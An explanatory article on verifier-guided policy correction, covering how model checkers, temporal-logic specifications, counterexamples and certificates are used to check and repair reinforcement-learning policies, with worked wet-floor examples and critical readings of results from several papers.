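# Verifier-guided policy correction: using a model checker's output to steer or repair a learning agent's policy

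## What a policy, a verifier and a correction loop are

Verifier-guided policy correction is a family of methods for training software agents. A learning algorithm produces a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. A second program, the verifier, tries to prove that the policy meets a precisely stated requirement. When the proof fails, the verifier usually returns evidence of the failure, which the learning algorithm uses to change the policy. The policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, and the verifier comes from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish properties of hardware and software.

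Many of these verifiers are model checkers, programs that systematically explore the states of a model. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the probabilistic kind back to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. Researchers later applied it to network protocols, airbags and pacemakers. More recently they have turned to robots and to producing policies that satisfy a specification, which has brought the field close to reinforcement learning. General-purpose tools for probabilistic model checking now include PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset.

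### Decision processes, policies and Markov chains

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action available in a state, the probabilities of the possible next states. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The learner looks for a policy that maximizes the expected return, which is the total reward, often with later rewards counting for less.

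A policy π specifies how to choose actions in a decision process. In the simplest case, it maps each state s to one action π(s), so the probability of moving from s to s′ is P(s, π(s), s′). With no choices left, the process is a Markov chain, which the literature calls the chain *induced* by the policy. This makes checking possible because the probability that the agent ever reaches an unsafe state has a single value on the chain. For a finite chain, solving a system of linear equations gives that value.

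Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, illustrate this with a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The die makes the game random, and one face lets the players choose which fruit to take. The full game has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.63. They then fixed that policy and used the induced chain to compute the probability that the players get all the cherries before the raven arrives. It was 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy chosen to collect the cherries. A model checker can therefore test a policy against a requirement that wasn't used to produce it.

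This also works when the policy is a neural network. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that starts from the initial state, queries the network for its action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats. The network's architecture does not matter. Holding the policy fixed can also shrink the model to be checked. In one collision-avoidance task, Storm ran out of memory on the full decision process, which had about 119 million transitions, but could check the chain under a trained policy, which had 29 million. In a taxi task, the number of states fell from 8,576 to 252.

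### Specifications

A specification states the requirement formally, usually as a formula of temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Most specifications in this field are of a few types. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A reachability property requires that something good eventually happens. A probability bound limits how often either kind of property may fail. Nearly all of these specifications can be written in one of three logics.

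*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes single runs of a system. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must visit two offices again and again, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at least once:

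G F office1 ∧ G F office2 ∧ G (busy → ¬conference) ∧ F breakroom

"G F" means that at every moment, there is another visit still to come. The third part is the safety property, and the last is plain reachability.

*ACTL* formulas describe the tree of all possible futures and quantify only over *all* branches (the A stands for "all"). For example, AG (wet → AX ¬wet) means that on every branch, whenever the agent is on a wet patch, it is not on one in any possible next state. Because ACTL quantifies only over all branches, an ACTL property that holds in a simplified model with every behaviour of the real system, plus some extra ones, also holds in the real system.

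*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) adds numerical bounds on probability and time. The formula P≤0.05 [F≤10 unsafe] requires that the agent reach an unsafe state within 10 steps with probability at most 5%. On a decision process with open choices, a model checker usually checks whether such a bound holds for every policy. On an induced chain it checks the bound for a single policy, which is the check a correction loop requires.

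### What a verifier takes in and what it returns

A verifier generally takes in a policy, a model of the environment and a specification, but some verifiers don't need the model. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls these step-wise. Given a region of possible sensor readings, a step-wise verifier decides whether the policy network ever picks a forbidden action there, such as "forward" with an obstacle straight ahead. Step-wise tools are the most mature, but they can't detect errors that build up over many steps, so a policy can pass every local check and still cause a collision. To rule that out, the verifier has to analyze how the policy and environment interact over many steps.

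The verifier can return one of three results. The first is a proof that the specification holds. The second is a counterexample, which is evidence of a violation and may be a state, a path, a set of paths, a region of states or a small part of the model. The third is "unknown", which means the verifier ran out of time or memory or its method was too coarse to decide.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a violating policy safe. It is *complete* if, given enough time and memory, it always reaches a correct verdict, either a proof or a real counterexample. Researchers in this field want soundness, but completeness takes a lot of computation. Marzari and colleagues note that even the step-wise question is NP-hard for common neural networks. The running time of exact methods grows exponentially with network size in the worst case.

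Most practical verifiers therefore give up some completeness and work with an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every behaviour that can occur and possibly some that cannot. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) explains that if this larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does the real system. A "safe" verdict is therefore still a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm caused by behaviour that cannot occur.

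A verifier can report a *spurious counterexample*, a violation that the real policy would never commit. Suppose a cart starts at a position x between 0 and 1, the policy moves it left by x/2, and a drop lies to the left of −0.3. The new position is x/2, which is between 0 and 0.5, so the cart is safe. But a verifier that tracks the position and the move as separate ranges subtracts a move between 0 and 0.5 from a position between 0 and 1. It gets a new position between −0.5 and 1, which overlaps the drop, so it reports a violation. Splitting the starting range in half fixes this. The same arithmetic gives [−0.25, 0.5] from [0, 0.5] and [0, 0.75] from [0.5, 1]. Neither range touches the drop, so the verifier can prove the cart safe. Verifiers often refine ranges this way, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

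Tools differ in what they print when an over-approximation touches the unsafe region. Some report "unknown" and split further. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for decision-tree policies that prints "unsafe", with a warning that this verdict may be inaccurate. If the verifier runs out of memory, it gives a partial result instead, the number of steps for which it has proved the policy safe.

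A *falsifier* searches for violations by simulation or optimisation, usually quickly and with few assumptions about the system. Any violation it finds is real, at least in the simulator, but unlike a verifier, it cannot prove that there are none.

### A worked example

An agent has to cross a floor to a goal. Under its policy, the agent goes from the start directly to the goal with probability 0.7, lands on a wet patch with probability 0.2, and slips into an unsafe state with probability 0.1. The policy makes the agent hurry across the wet patch, where it enters the unsafe state with probability 0.5 and otherwise reaches the goal. The goal and the unsafe state are both final. The specification, P≤0.15 [F unsafe], requires that the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state be at most 0.15.

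Two paths end badly. The direct slip has probability 0.1, and the path over the wet patch has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Their total probability is 0.2, which exceeds the limit of 0.15, so the policy fails.

In LTL, one bad run is enough to refute "never unsafe". Here, neither path's probability exceeds the bound, so neither path alone is a counterexample. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) uses the standard definition, in which a counterexample to an upper bound is a set of paths that all reach the bad outcome and whose probabilities add up to more than the bound. The smallest such set here contains both paths. For a lower bound on reaching a goal, a counterexample is a set of paths that all miss the goal and whose probabilities add up to more than one minus the bound. If the specification required the agent to reach the goal with probability at least 0.85, the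 same two paths would be a counterexample, because they miss the goal with a combined probability of 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 allowed.

A counterexample made up of a set of paths can become unwieldy. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) discusses systems that go round a loop and fail with a small probability ε on each pass. The first n failing paths have a total probability of 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01 and a bound of one half, the counterexample needs 69 paths, which are nearly identical and therefore little help. For some properties, no finite set is enough. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) covers both path sets and the alternative of returning the critical part of the model, which here is just the loop and its exit.

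In the wet-floor example, suppose the agent has a second action on the patch, walking slowly, which leads to an unsafe state with probability only 0.1. If the corrected policy chooses this action, the total probability of becoming unsafe falls to 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12, which meets the bound.

One can prove this without adding up paths by finding a *certificate*, which is a checkable object (usually a function over states) whose existence proves the specification. For example, let V(unsafe) = 1, V(wet) = 0.1, V(start) = 0.12 and V(goal) = 0. To be a certificate, V must be at least 1 in the unsafe state, and in every other state it must be at least its average value one step later.

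| State | V | Least value the rule allows | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 1 | 1 | yes |
| wet | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 | yes |
| start | 0.12 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12 | yes |
| goal | 0 | 0 | yes |

V(s) is an upper bound on the probability of ever becoming unsafe from s. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Let pₙ(s) be the probability of becoming unsafe within n steps from s. When n = 0, this is 1 in the unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so it is nowhere above V. Now suppose pₙ is nowhere above V. Then pₙ₊₁(s), the average of pₙ one step later, is at most the average of V, which the rule keeps at or below V(s). So the bound holds for every n, and the probability of ever becoming unsafe from the start is at most 0.12, below 0.15. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) prove the general version for all finite decision processes in *Fixed Point Certificates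 for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. In continuous state spaces, close relatives of V are called supermartingale certificates.

V need not be exact. V(wet) = 0.2 and V(start) = 0.15 also pass, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.14, which is below 0.15. V(wet) = 0.3 and V(start) = 0.15 fail, because V(start) would have to be at least 0.16. The policy is still safe in that case, so a failed certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe. A certificate is also specific to one policy. Under the hurrying action, V(wet) would have to be at least 0.5, so the old V fails there.

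Lower bounds, such as "reaches the goal with probability at least 0.85", are harder to certify than upper bounds. If the agent waits forever in a state with value 1, that value equals the average value one step later, even though the agent never reaches the goal. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second function that shows that the goal lies within a finite distance.

Certificates are useful because finding V may take a large program that can make mistakes, while checking V takes a few multiplications per state. Model checkers have bugs and rounding errors like other software. When the same researchers extended Storm to produce certificates, checking the certificates exposed mistakes in their own code.

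### The correction loop

Put the verifier and the learner in a cycle and the result is a *correction loop*. In outline:

```
input: policy π, model M, specification φ, round limit N
E ← empty set                        # evidence so far

repeat at most N times:
    result ← Verify(π, M, φ)

    if result is a proof:
        return π together with the proof

    if result is "unknown" or a spurious counterexample:
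        refine the verifier's approximation, or allow it more time

    if result is a real counterexample c:
        add c to E
        π ← Correct(π, E)

return "no verified policy found"
```

The loop needs one correction in the wet-floor example. The verifier returns two paths, and the policy has an alternative on only one of them, at the wet patch. The learner switches to walking slowly there, and the second check succeeds. The loop has a round limit because sometimes no policy can meet the bound. If the bound were 0.05, for example, every policy would fail because the direct slip alone has probability 0.1, and the loop would continue until it reached the limit.

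The pattern comes from program synthesis, where it is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner proposes a candidate, a verifier refutes it with a counterexample, and the learner tries again. Zhou and Li point out that a synthesised program only has to be correct, while a policy also has to perform its task well. For example, an agent that never leaves the start satisfies the wet-floor specification but fails at its task.

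Nearly all the differences between methods are in the Correct step. It may retrain the policy from the states where it failed, penalize those states, or change a few of the network's weights. Some methods depart further from the outline by learning the certificate along with the policy.

It also matters when the loop starts. *Verification during training* calls the verifier between updates, while the policy is still learning its task. *Repair* takes a trained policy that violates the specification and changes it until it complies, preferably without losing much of its ability. Repair has a competent policy to start from and an obvious baseline for comparison, whereas during training each update can invalidate the last proof. Checking a policy during training also does not necessarily correct it. Gross and colleagues' tool, for example, lets a developer verify a policy at any stage of training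 but does not change the training process.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

The phrase "safe reinforcement learning" covers quite different goals. The *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018) repeats Javier García's 2015 definition, under which an agent respects safety constraints during learning "and/or" deployment. An agent that violates the constraints while learning can therefore still meet the definition if it respects them once deployed.

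The most modest aim is to verify only the final policy. The learner may crash any number of times during training, provided the verifier proves that the final policy meets its specification. This is fine in a simulator, which can be reset after a crash, but *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that it doesn't help a system that has to learn in the real world.

Anderson and colleagues formally distinguish two safety requirements for training, which they treat as a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, πₘ. The weaker one requires only the final policy, πₘ, to be safe. The stronger one requires every πᵢ to be safe, so each intermediate policy must pass the verifier and training must begin from a policy already known to be safe.

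The third aim is that every action taken while learning is safe. The second aim doesn't guarantee this, because learners often depart from their current policy to explore. Suppose the verified policy on the wet patch is to walk slowly, but the learner tries each of the two actions half of the time to gather data. The chance of becoming unsafe on the patch is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, the total is 0.16, and the learner exceeds a bound that the verified policy meets. Verifying the behaviour that collects the data, including exploration, avoids this problem. Anderson and colleagues' definition includes exploration because it covers every action to which the policy gives any probability.

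Probability bounds also allow failures during training. If every intermediate policy has an unsafe probability of 0.12, within the bound of 0.15, about 12 failures are still expected over 100 training episodes. Preventing all failures requires an absolute specification rather than a probabilistic one, and usually a *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces an action that would violate the specification. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that every state the learner visits is safe if the assumptions about the environment hold and the algorithm screens each action.

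That guarantee does not carry over to the other aims either. A shield can stop even a very unsafe network from acting unsafely throughout training, but the network itself is still unverified when the shield is removed.

### Why average return cannot replace a check

If a policy collects high reward over thousands of test episodes, why verify it at all?

One reason is that return and safety can favour different actions even when both are known exactly. Suppose that on the wet floor hurrying gets the agent to the goal on time for a reward of 10, walking slowly gets it there late for a reward of 5, and an unsafe ending earns no reward. From the wet patch, hurrying has an expected return of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and walking slowly 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A learner that maximises return will therefore hurry and violate the specification. A penalty above 1.25 for unsafe endings would reverse the preference, but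 the designer has to find that number, and still could not tell from a high return afterwards whether the unsafe probability is 0.12 or 0.16.

Zhou and Li measured this kind of gap on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart must balance a pole. They called a state unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees while the cart was more than 0.3 units off centre on the same side. The policy that balanced longest, 165 steps on average, had learned from 2,000 demonstrations, none of which reached an unsafe state. The model checker calculated a 49.1% probability that this policy would reach one, so the demonstrations had evidently not taught it what to avoid. The model came from sampled data, so the accuracy of that figure depends on the samples.

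The other reason is that an average over sampled test episodes can miss very rare failures, even if the reward penalises every violation. König and colleagues found a cart-pole policy with near-maximal return that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would catch such a failure about once in 8,000 tries. Whether a failure this rare matters depends on the specification. The policy would satisfy a 5% bound on the probability of failure, but it violates a requirement that the pole never fall from any permitted start, and a realistic number of test runs would probably not reveal the violation.

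The check cannot replace the return either. The safest cart-pole policy that Zhou and Li could compute had an unsafe probability of zero, but it kept the pole up for only 8 steps. It let the pole drop before the cart had moved far enough to break the rule.

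## Training the policy on the situations the verifier found

The most direct way to use a counterexample is to train the agent on the situations where it fails, which doesn't require changing the learning algorithm. Training episodes normally begin from the ordinary starting conditions, and a competent agent already handles nearly all of them. For example, if the cart-pole policy that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts trained for another 500 episodes, it would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of meeting a failing start. Once a verifier has located the failing region, training episodes can start there instead.

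### Practice inside a counterexample

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) presents a method for an agent that has no map and finds out that a state is unsafe only by entering it. The specification is P≤λ [F unsafe], where the designer chooses the bound λ. Training alternates between online phases in the real environment and offline phases in small simulations made from counterexamples.

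In the online phases the agent uses Q-learning. For every state s and action a, it stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking a in s. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. In continuous environments, a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) supplies the estimates instead of a table.

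Meanwhile, a Bayesian test tracks how often episodes end in an unsafe state. After each episode, it updates a probability distribution over the agent's true violation rate. It stops the online phase when the odds that this rate exceeds λ rise above a preset threshold. Ji and Filieri set the threshold to 1 in their main experiments, so offline practice began once the rate was more likely to be above λ than below it. They required at least 50 samples first, to avoid false alarms from a few unlucky episodes.

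The next step turns the recorded episodes into a model small enough to check. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of boxes (ranges of values for each state variable) that covers every unsafe state the agent has visited. The boxes may also cover a few visited safe states, up to 5% of them in most of the experiments. Each region of the resulting partition becomes one state of an abstract decision process, and the recorded frequencies give its transition probabilities. The algorithm merges neighbouring regions with the same label if they behave almost identically, which keeps the model detailed near danger and coarse elsewhere. In one grid world this reduced 3,200 states to 30. The model treats unexplored states as safe, so it can't include a hazard until the agent has encountered it.

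From this model, an optimiser extracts a minimal counterexample submodel, the smallest set of transitions within which the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds λ. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its core is:

```
minimise    Σ w(ℓ)·x(ℓ) − ½·w₀·p(s₀)

subject to  p(s₀) > λ
            p(s) = 1                                  for unsafe s

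            and for every other s:
            Σ_a π(s,a) ≤ 1
            p(s) ≤ Σ_a π(s,a)
            p(s) ≤ 1 − π(s,a) + Σ_s′ p(s,a,s′)        for each a
            p(s,a,s′) ≤ x(ℓ)                          for each a, s′
            p(s,a,s′) ≤ P(s,a,s′)·p(s′)               for each a, s′
```

The variable x(ℓ) is 1 if the submodel includes the transition ℓ from s to s′ under action a, and 0 otherwise. Likewise, π(s,a) is 1 if the submodel chooses action a in state s. The quantity p(s) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s using only the included transitions, and p(s,a,s′) is the part of that probability that runs through s′. The constraint p(s₀) > λ requires a violation from the initial state s₀. The objective keeps the number of transitions small, and further constraints exclude loops that never reach an unsafe state.

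This program looks for *any* choice of actions in the model that breaks the bound, and the agent might rarely take some of those actions. Ji and Filieri therefore set the weight w(ℓ) to one minus the action's normalised Q-value. Actions that the agent rates highly add less to the total weight that the optimiser minimises, so it favours violations that the agent is likely to commit.

In the earlier wet-floor example, with λ = 0.15, the smallest submodel has three transitions. One leads from the start to the unsafe state, one from the start to the wet patch, and one from the patch to the unsafe state when the agent hurries. Together they account for the full 0.2 probability of reaching the unsafe state, and removing any one of them leaves only 0.1.

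One counterexample shows only one way to fail. To find others, the algorithm solves the problem again with a *blocking clause*, a constraint that sets x(ℓ) to 0 for some of the transitions it has already used. On the wet floor, blocking the hurrying action leaves no counterexample, because walking slowly gives a probability of 0.12. In the four test environments, the optimiser averaged between 6 and 21 counterexamples per offline phase.

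The agent then practises inside each submodel. The simulator takes the action that the submodel prescribes, draws the next abstract state and replays a matching transition from the agent's recorded episodes. If the records contain no match, the simulator discards the run. When a run reaches an unsafe state, the agent receives a penalty, and repeated Q-learning updates pass the penalty back to the actions that led there. Their estimated values fall, so the agent chooses them less often in the next online phase, although none is forbidden.

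Even one update can change what the agent does. Suppose it has learned the returns from the earlier example for the wet patch, 5 for hurrying and 4.5 for walking slowly, and α = 0.1. A penalty of −1 lowers the estimate for hurrying to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 4.4, so the agent now prefers to walk slowly.

### Safety rates in four environments

Ji and Filieri compared learners using this method with the same learners without offline practice, over ten runs each. In DiscreteGrid, the agent has to visit two goals in order, and 15% of its moves go in a random direction. FrozenLake is an 8 × 8 grid with holes in the ice, where the agent moves as intended only a third of the time. HybridGrid has the same layout as DiscreteGrid but uses continuous positions. MarsRover uses terrain from a canyon on Mars, with unsafe regions that boxes cannot fit exactly. The safety rate is the share of episodes without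 a violation.

| Environment | Safety rate, standard | Safety rate, with counterexamples | Relative rise in safety rate | Relative fall in violations | Reward, standard | Reward, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.299 | 0.572 | 91.3% | 38.9% | 0.924 | 0.99 |
| FrozenLake | 0.339 | 0.443 | 30.7% | 15.7% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| HybridGrid | 0.548 | 0.687 | 25.4% | 30.8% | 0.753 | 0.78 |
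| MarsRover | 0.681 | 0.775 | 13.8% | 29.5% | 0.947 | 0.86 |

The paper's abstract gives the result as an average 40.3% reduction in safety violations. But 40.3% is the mean relative rise in the safety *rate*, as the paper's introduction correctly puts it:

(91.3 + 30.7 + 25.4 + 13.8) / 4 = 40.3

DiscreteGrid raises this figure because its standard agent was safe so rarely that a moderate absolute gain nearly doubled its safety rate. The other three environments average 23.3%. The violation rate, which is one minus the safety rate, fell from 0.701 to 0.428 in DiscreteGrid, a cut of 38.9%. The average cut over all four environments is 28.7%, which is still a useful improvement. The average reward rose in three environments and fell in MarsRover.

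The paper also reports a 29.1% improvement over LCRL, a method that reshapes the reward to encourage behaviour that satisfies an LTL formula. This is again a relative rise in the safety rate, and it averages only two results, 47.8% in DiscreteGrid and 10.5% in FrozenLake.

None of the safety rates in the table reaches its target of 1 − λ, which was 0.65 for FrozenLake and 0.8 for the others. The rates appear to be averages over all of training, including the early episodes. In DiscreteGrid, for example, the agent did pass its target and needed no offline phase after the first 1,000 episodes. The settings made little difference in FrozenLake. The safety rate stayed between 40% and 46% for penalties from −0.1 to −1 and for 20 to 100 practice episodes per counterexample. It fell below 40% when the Bayesian test had a threshold of 10, which made it trigger practice less readily.

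It is hard to tell from these results how much the counterexamples contributed, because the agents that had them also received extra updates and extra penalties. A closer comparison would be an agent that replays its recorded failures with the same penalty but without model checking, and Ji and Filieri did not test one.

### What the convergence propositions promise

Ji and Filieri support the method with two main propositions. The abstract model may wrongly label safe states as unsafe and so discourage the agent from entering them. One proposition states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rate of such errors eventually falls below any chosen bound u. They argue that the agent never stops exploring entirely, so it has some chance of visiting every reachable state, and the recorded sample keeps growing. A union of s boxes can fit only shapes of limited complexity, so a finite sample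 is enough to determine the boxes to this accuracy. The required sample size grows roughly as (s log s)/u, ignoring a further logarithmic factor.

The paper notes that this result is weaker in practice because boxes have a minimum width, so a safe passage between two hazards may stay mislabelled if it is narrower than that. If the best route runs through the passage, offline practice will make the agent less likely to find that route, though it still could.

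The other proposition is that if some maximal-reward policy satisfies the safety requirement, the learner eventually converges to such a policy. Online Q-learning already converges to maximal reward as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Offline penalties push the agent away from unsafe policies with equal reward, and once it has settled on a safe one, the test triggers practice only on occasional false alarms. The underlying convergence theorem applies to finite state and action spaces, so it does not directly cover the deep Q-networks in HybridGrid and MarsRover.

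The premise that some maximal-reward policy is safe is also a strong one. On the wet floor, hurrying earns more than walking slowly, so the only maximal-reward policy violates the bound of 0.15. The offline penalty pushes the estimate for hurrying down to 4.4, online experience pulls it back towards 5, and the agent goes back and forth. Ji and Filieri acknowledge this case and expect fewer failures during exploration but eventual convergence to the unsafe policy. The designer then has to relax the safety requirement or decide whether to put reward ahead of safety, for example by limiting how often offline practice can reuse the same counterexample.

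Neither proposition limits the number of violations along the way, and the argument about the abstract model even relies on the agent eventually reaching every reachable unsafe state.

### Walking a violation back in time

Ji and Filieri's simulations begin at the initial state, so the agent has to make every earlier decision before it reaches the failure. Starting closer to the failure saves time, but starting at the violation itself is useless because the pole has already fallen or the car has crashed. Starting one step earlier is often too late as well. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car approaching an obstacle so fast that no available action can prevent a crash.

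The mistake can lie many steps before the collision. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If its controller acts every tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres between decisions, so its last chance to brake in time comes 20 steps before the collision. An agent that always starts 10 steps before the collision will crash whatever it does, so it cannot learn to avoid it.

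Kresse and colleagues' algorithm, ReachECO, searches for how far before a violation the controller's actions need to change. It begins with the states from which the current action leads to a violation and checks whether another action would avoid it. If none does, it goes back one step and looks for a safe continuation one step longer. It repeats this until it finds one or reaches the initial states. In a cruise-control task with a large set of starting states, this meant looking at least 11 steps ahead. ReachECO then patches the controller's actions directly instead of retraining it.

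The VESPA loop of König and colleagues applies the same idea to training, with a fixed distance. Its policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of threshold tests on single variables, such as whether the pole's angle is below 0.03. Each leaf of the tree therefore covers a box of states and prescribes one action for all of them. The verifier starts with the box of permitted initial states and repeats the following steps:

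1. Cut each box along the tree's thresholds, so that every piece has a single action.
2. Apply that action to the whole piece and enclose the states that can result in a new box.
3. Drop any box that lies inside another with the same action.
4. Check whether any remaining box reaches into the unsafe region.

The verifier can use *zonotopes* instead of boxes. These are symmetric shapes that can slant, so they can represent how two variables change together. The false alarm in the earlier example of the cart and the drop occurred because the verifier lost such a connection. Zonotopes track linear motion exactly but lose some precision at the tree's cuts, where boxes are exact. König and colleagues used boxes for CartPole, where the policies switch actions often, and zonotopes for MountainCar, where position and velocity depend strongly on each other.

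When a box reaches the unsafe region, the algorithm keeps only the part of the box that violates the specification. It has stored the actions that led there, so it can run the dynamics backwards, one action at a time, to find the region the agent came from. For CartPole it goes back 10 steps, which König and colleagues chose after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14 on separate policies. In MountainCar the car must swing back and forth to gain enough energy to climb a hill, and the specification requires it to reach the top within 200 steps. A failure shows up only at the end, but the first few actions may have caused it, so the algorithm goes back all 200 steps.

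The policy then trains on a mixture of start states:

D_mix = (1 − p) D₀ + p · (average of the uniform distributions over the counterexample regions)

D₀ is the ordinary distribution of starts and p = 0.5, so about half of the episodes begin in regions the verifier flagged. The other half should keep the policy from forgetting the ordinary task. Each flagged region is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its size. An episode that begins partway through the task runs only for the steps that remain. After 100,000 environment steps, the verifier checks the new policy. On CartPole, the new policy replaces the old one only if its proof covers at least as many steps. On MountainCar, the new policy must be safe from a larger share of the starting positions than the old one.

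Some of these counterexamples are spurious. For 18 CartPole policies, König and colleagues split the starting region behind the first reported violation into 16 parts and checked each separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every part proved safe beyond the step of the reported violation. But in MountainCar, 98.6% of the starting regions without a safety proof contained a real failure. A spurious counterexample does limited harm when it only supplies a start state, because the agent might practise somewhere it would never go, but it isn't taught that a harmless action was wrong.

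### How much the counterexamples add

König and colleagues included a control that Ji and Filieri's experiments lack. It runs the same loop of training rounds, with the same verifier and the same rule for accepting a new policy, but every training episode begins from an ordinary start.

| Result | Before | Loop without counterexamples | Loop with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: mean number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
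| CartPole: mean return (maximum 500) | 496 | 477 | 423 |
| MountainCar: runs with a policy proved safe | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| MountainCar: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, the full loop added at least 28.9 verified steps, and the loop without counterexamples added at least 21.4. By this measure, repeated training and checking account for about three quarters of the final gain and the counterexamples for about one quarter. The counterexamples' share was larger early on. After two rounds, the gain was 21.3 steps with them and 10.7 without, roughly double, and the loop without them needed ten rounds to match that 21.3. In paired runs from the same policy and random seed, the full loop was ahead in 26 of 48 after three rounds and behind in 5.

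The final comparison probably understates the benefit of training on counterexamples. When the verifier ran out of memory, the comparison counts only the steps it had already proved, and this happened in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and in 26 of the runs without them. No run produced a CartPole policy with a proof for all 200 steps.

The evidence from MountainCar is weaker. In 42 of the 60 pairs, both loops ended with a proof, and the loops with counterexamples took slightly fewer rounds (2.2 against 2.7). Where only one loop succeeded, it was the one with counterexamples in 11 pairs and the one without in 4. If counterexamples made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. That calculation also assumes the pairs are independent, although they all come from only six distinct starting policies. Training again and keeping the policies that verify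 better would have solved most of these runs without counterexamples.

Most of the loss of return on CartPole seems to come from starting episodes at counterexamples, perhaps because those episodes were even shorter than the others. The loop with counterexamples lost 73 points, while the loop without them lost only 19. König and colleagues suggest that return fell because training episodes ended at step 200 while the return counts up to 500 steps, so the policies had no practice in the later part. But both loops had this limit, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The median return with counterexamples was still 492, so a minority of badly affected policies pulled the mean down.

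Even policies with near-maximal returns needed this training. König and colleagues checked six such CartPole trees. None was verified for 200 steps, and one was verified for only 27. The six included the tree with the 12 failing starts, which passed a check of the first 10 steps, the horizon that earlier work on tree policies had used.

Retraining can also alter behaviour far from the failures. On the cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues compared their local patches with supervised fine-tuning on failures a verifier had found. They added safe transitions from the original controller to the fine-tuning data to limit unwanted changes. The fine-tuned controllers passed verification but differed from the originals in about 97% of the small regions that make up the policy, compared with about 8% for the patched controllers.

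### Counterexamples as demonstrations

An agent that practices from a hard starting state still has to discover good actions by trial and error. It may learn faster if it can copy them. A model checker's counterexample normally describes a failure, but if we ask the model checker to verify that the agent can *never* reach the goal, any counterexample is a path to the goal. The agent can then use that path as an expert's demonstration.

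*Formal Verification through Python* (Raviv, Reginiano and Bronshtein, 2022) describes using the model checker NuSMV for Frozen Lake. Before training, NuSMV checks whether the map has a solution. During training, it gives the agent a solution to learn from.

Raviv and colleagues extend this to slippery ice in a later workshop paper, *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods* (2023). After some training, they fix the agent's preferred action in every state and use a non-probabilistic model checker to test whether the resulting policy always reaches the goal. If it does not, they add the counterexample to training as an expert trajectory. A counterexample to that claim would be a run that misses the goal, so the useful demonstrations presumably come from checking the negated claim, that the policy never reaches it. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then calculates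 how likely the trained agent is to succeed.

On 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids, ordinary Q-learning ended with almost no chance of reaching the goal. Adding the demonstrations raised that chance considerably, especially when the ice was not very slippery. This makes sense because a non-probabilistic checker treats every move as certain to succeed and may return a path right beside a hole. The paper calls the work initial and leaves open how much formal verification matters here, since an ordinary route planner with the same map could also supply a path to the goal.

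The group has since moved to neural-network policies. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026) report up to 70% fewer training episodes on Frozen Lake and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

Demonstrations can also start from a failed run and show how to avoid the failure. In *Applying Formal Methods to Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu and Magill (2017) take each failed run from a simulator and try different actions at key states until they find a run that stays safe. They add that run to the data the policy imitates. Since failures are rare, they also use a constraint solver to find states close to the demonstrated ones where the policy acts very differently, and repeat the search from those states. On the video game Pong, the method needed several orders of magnitude less data.

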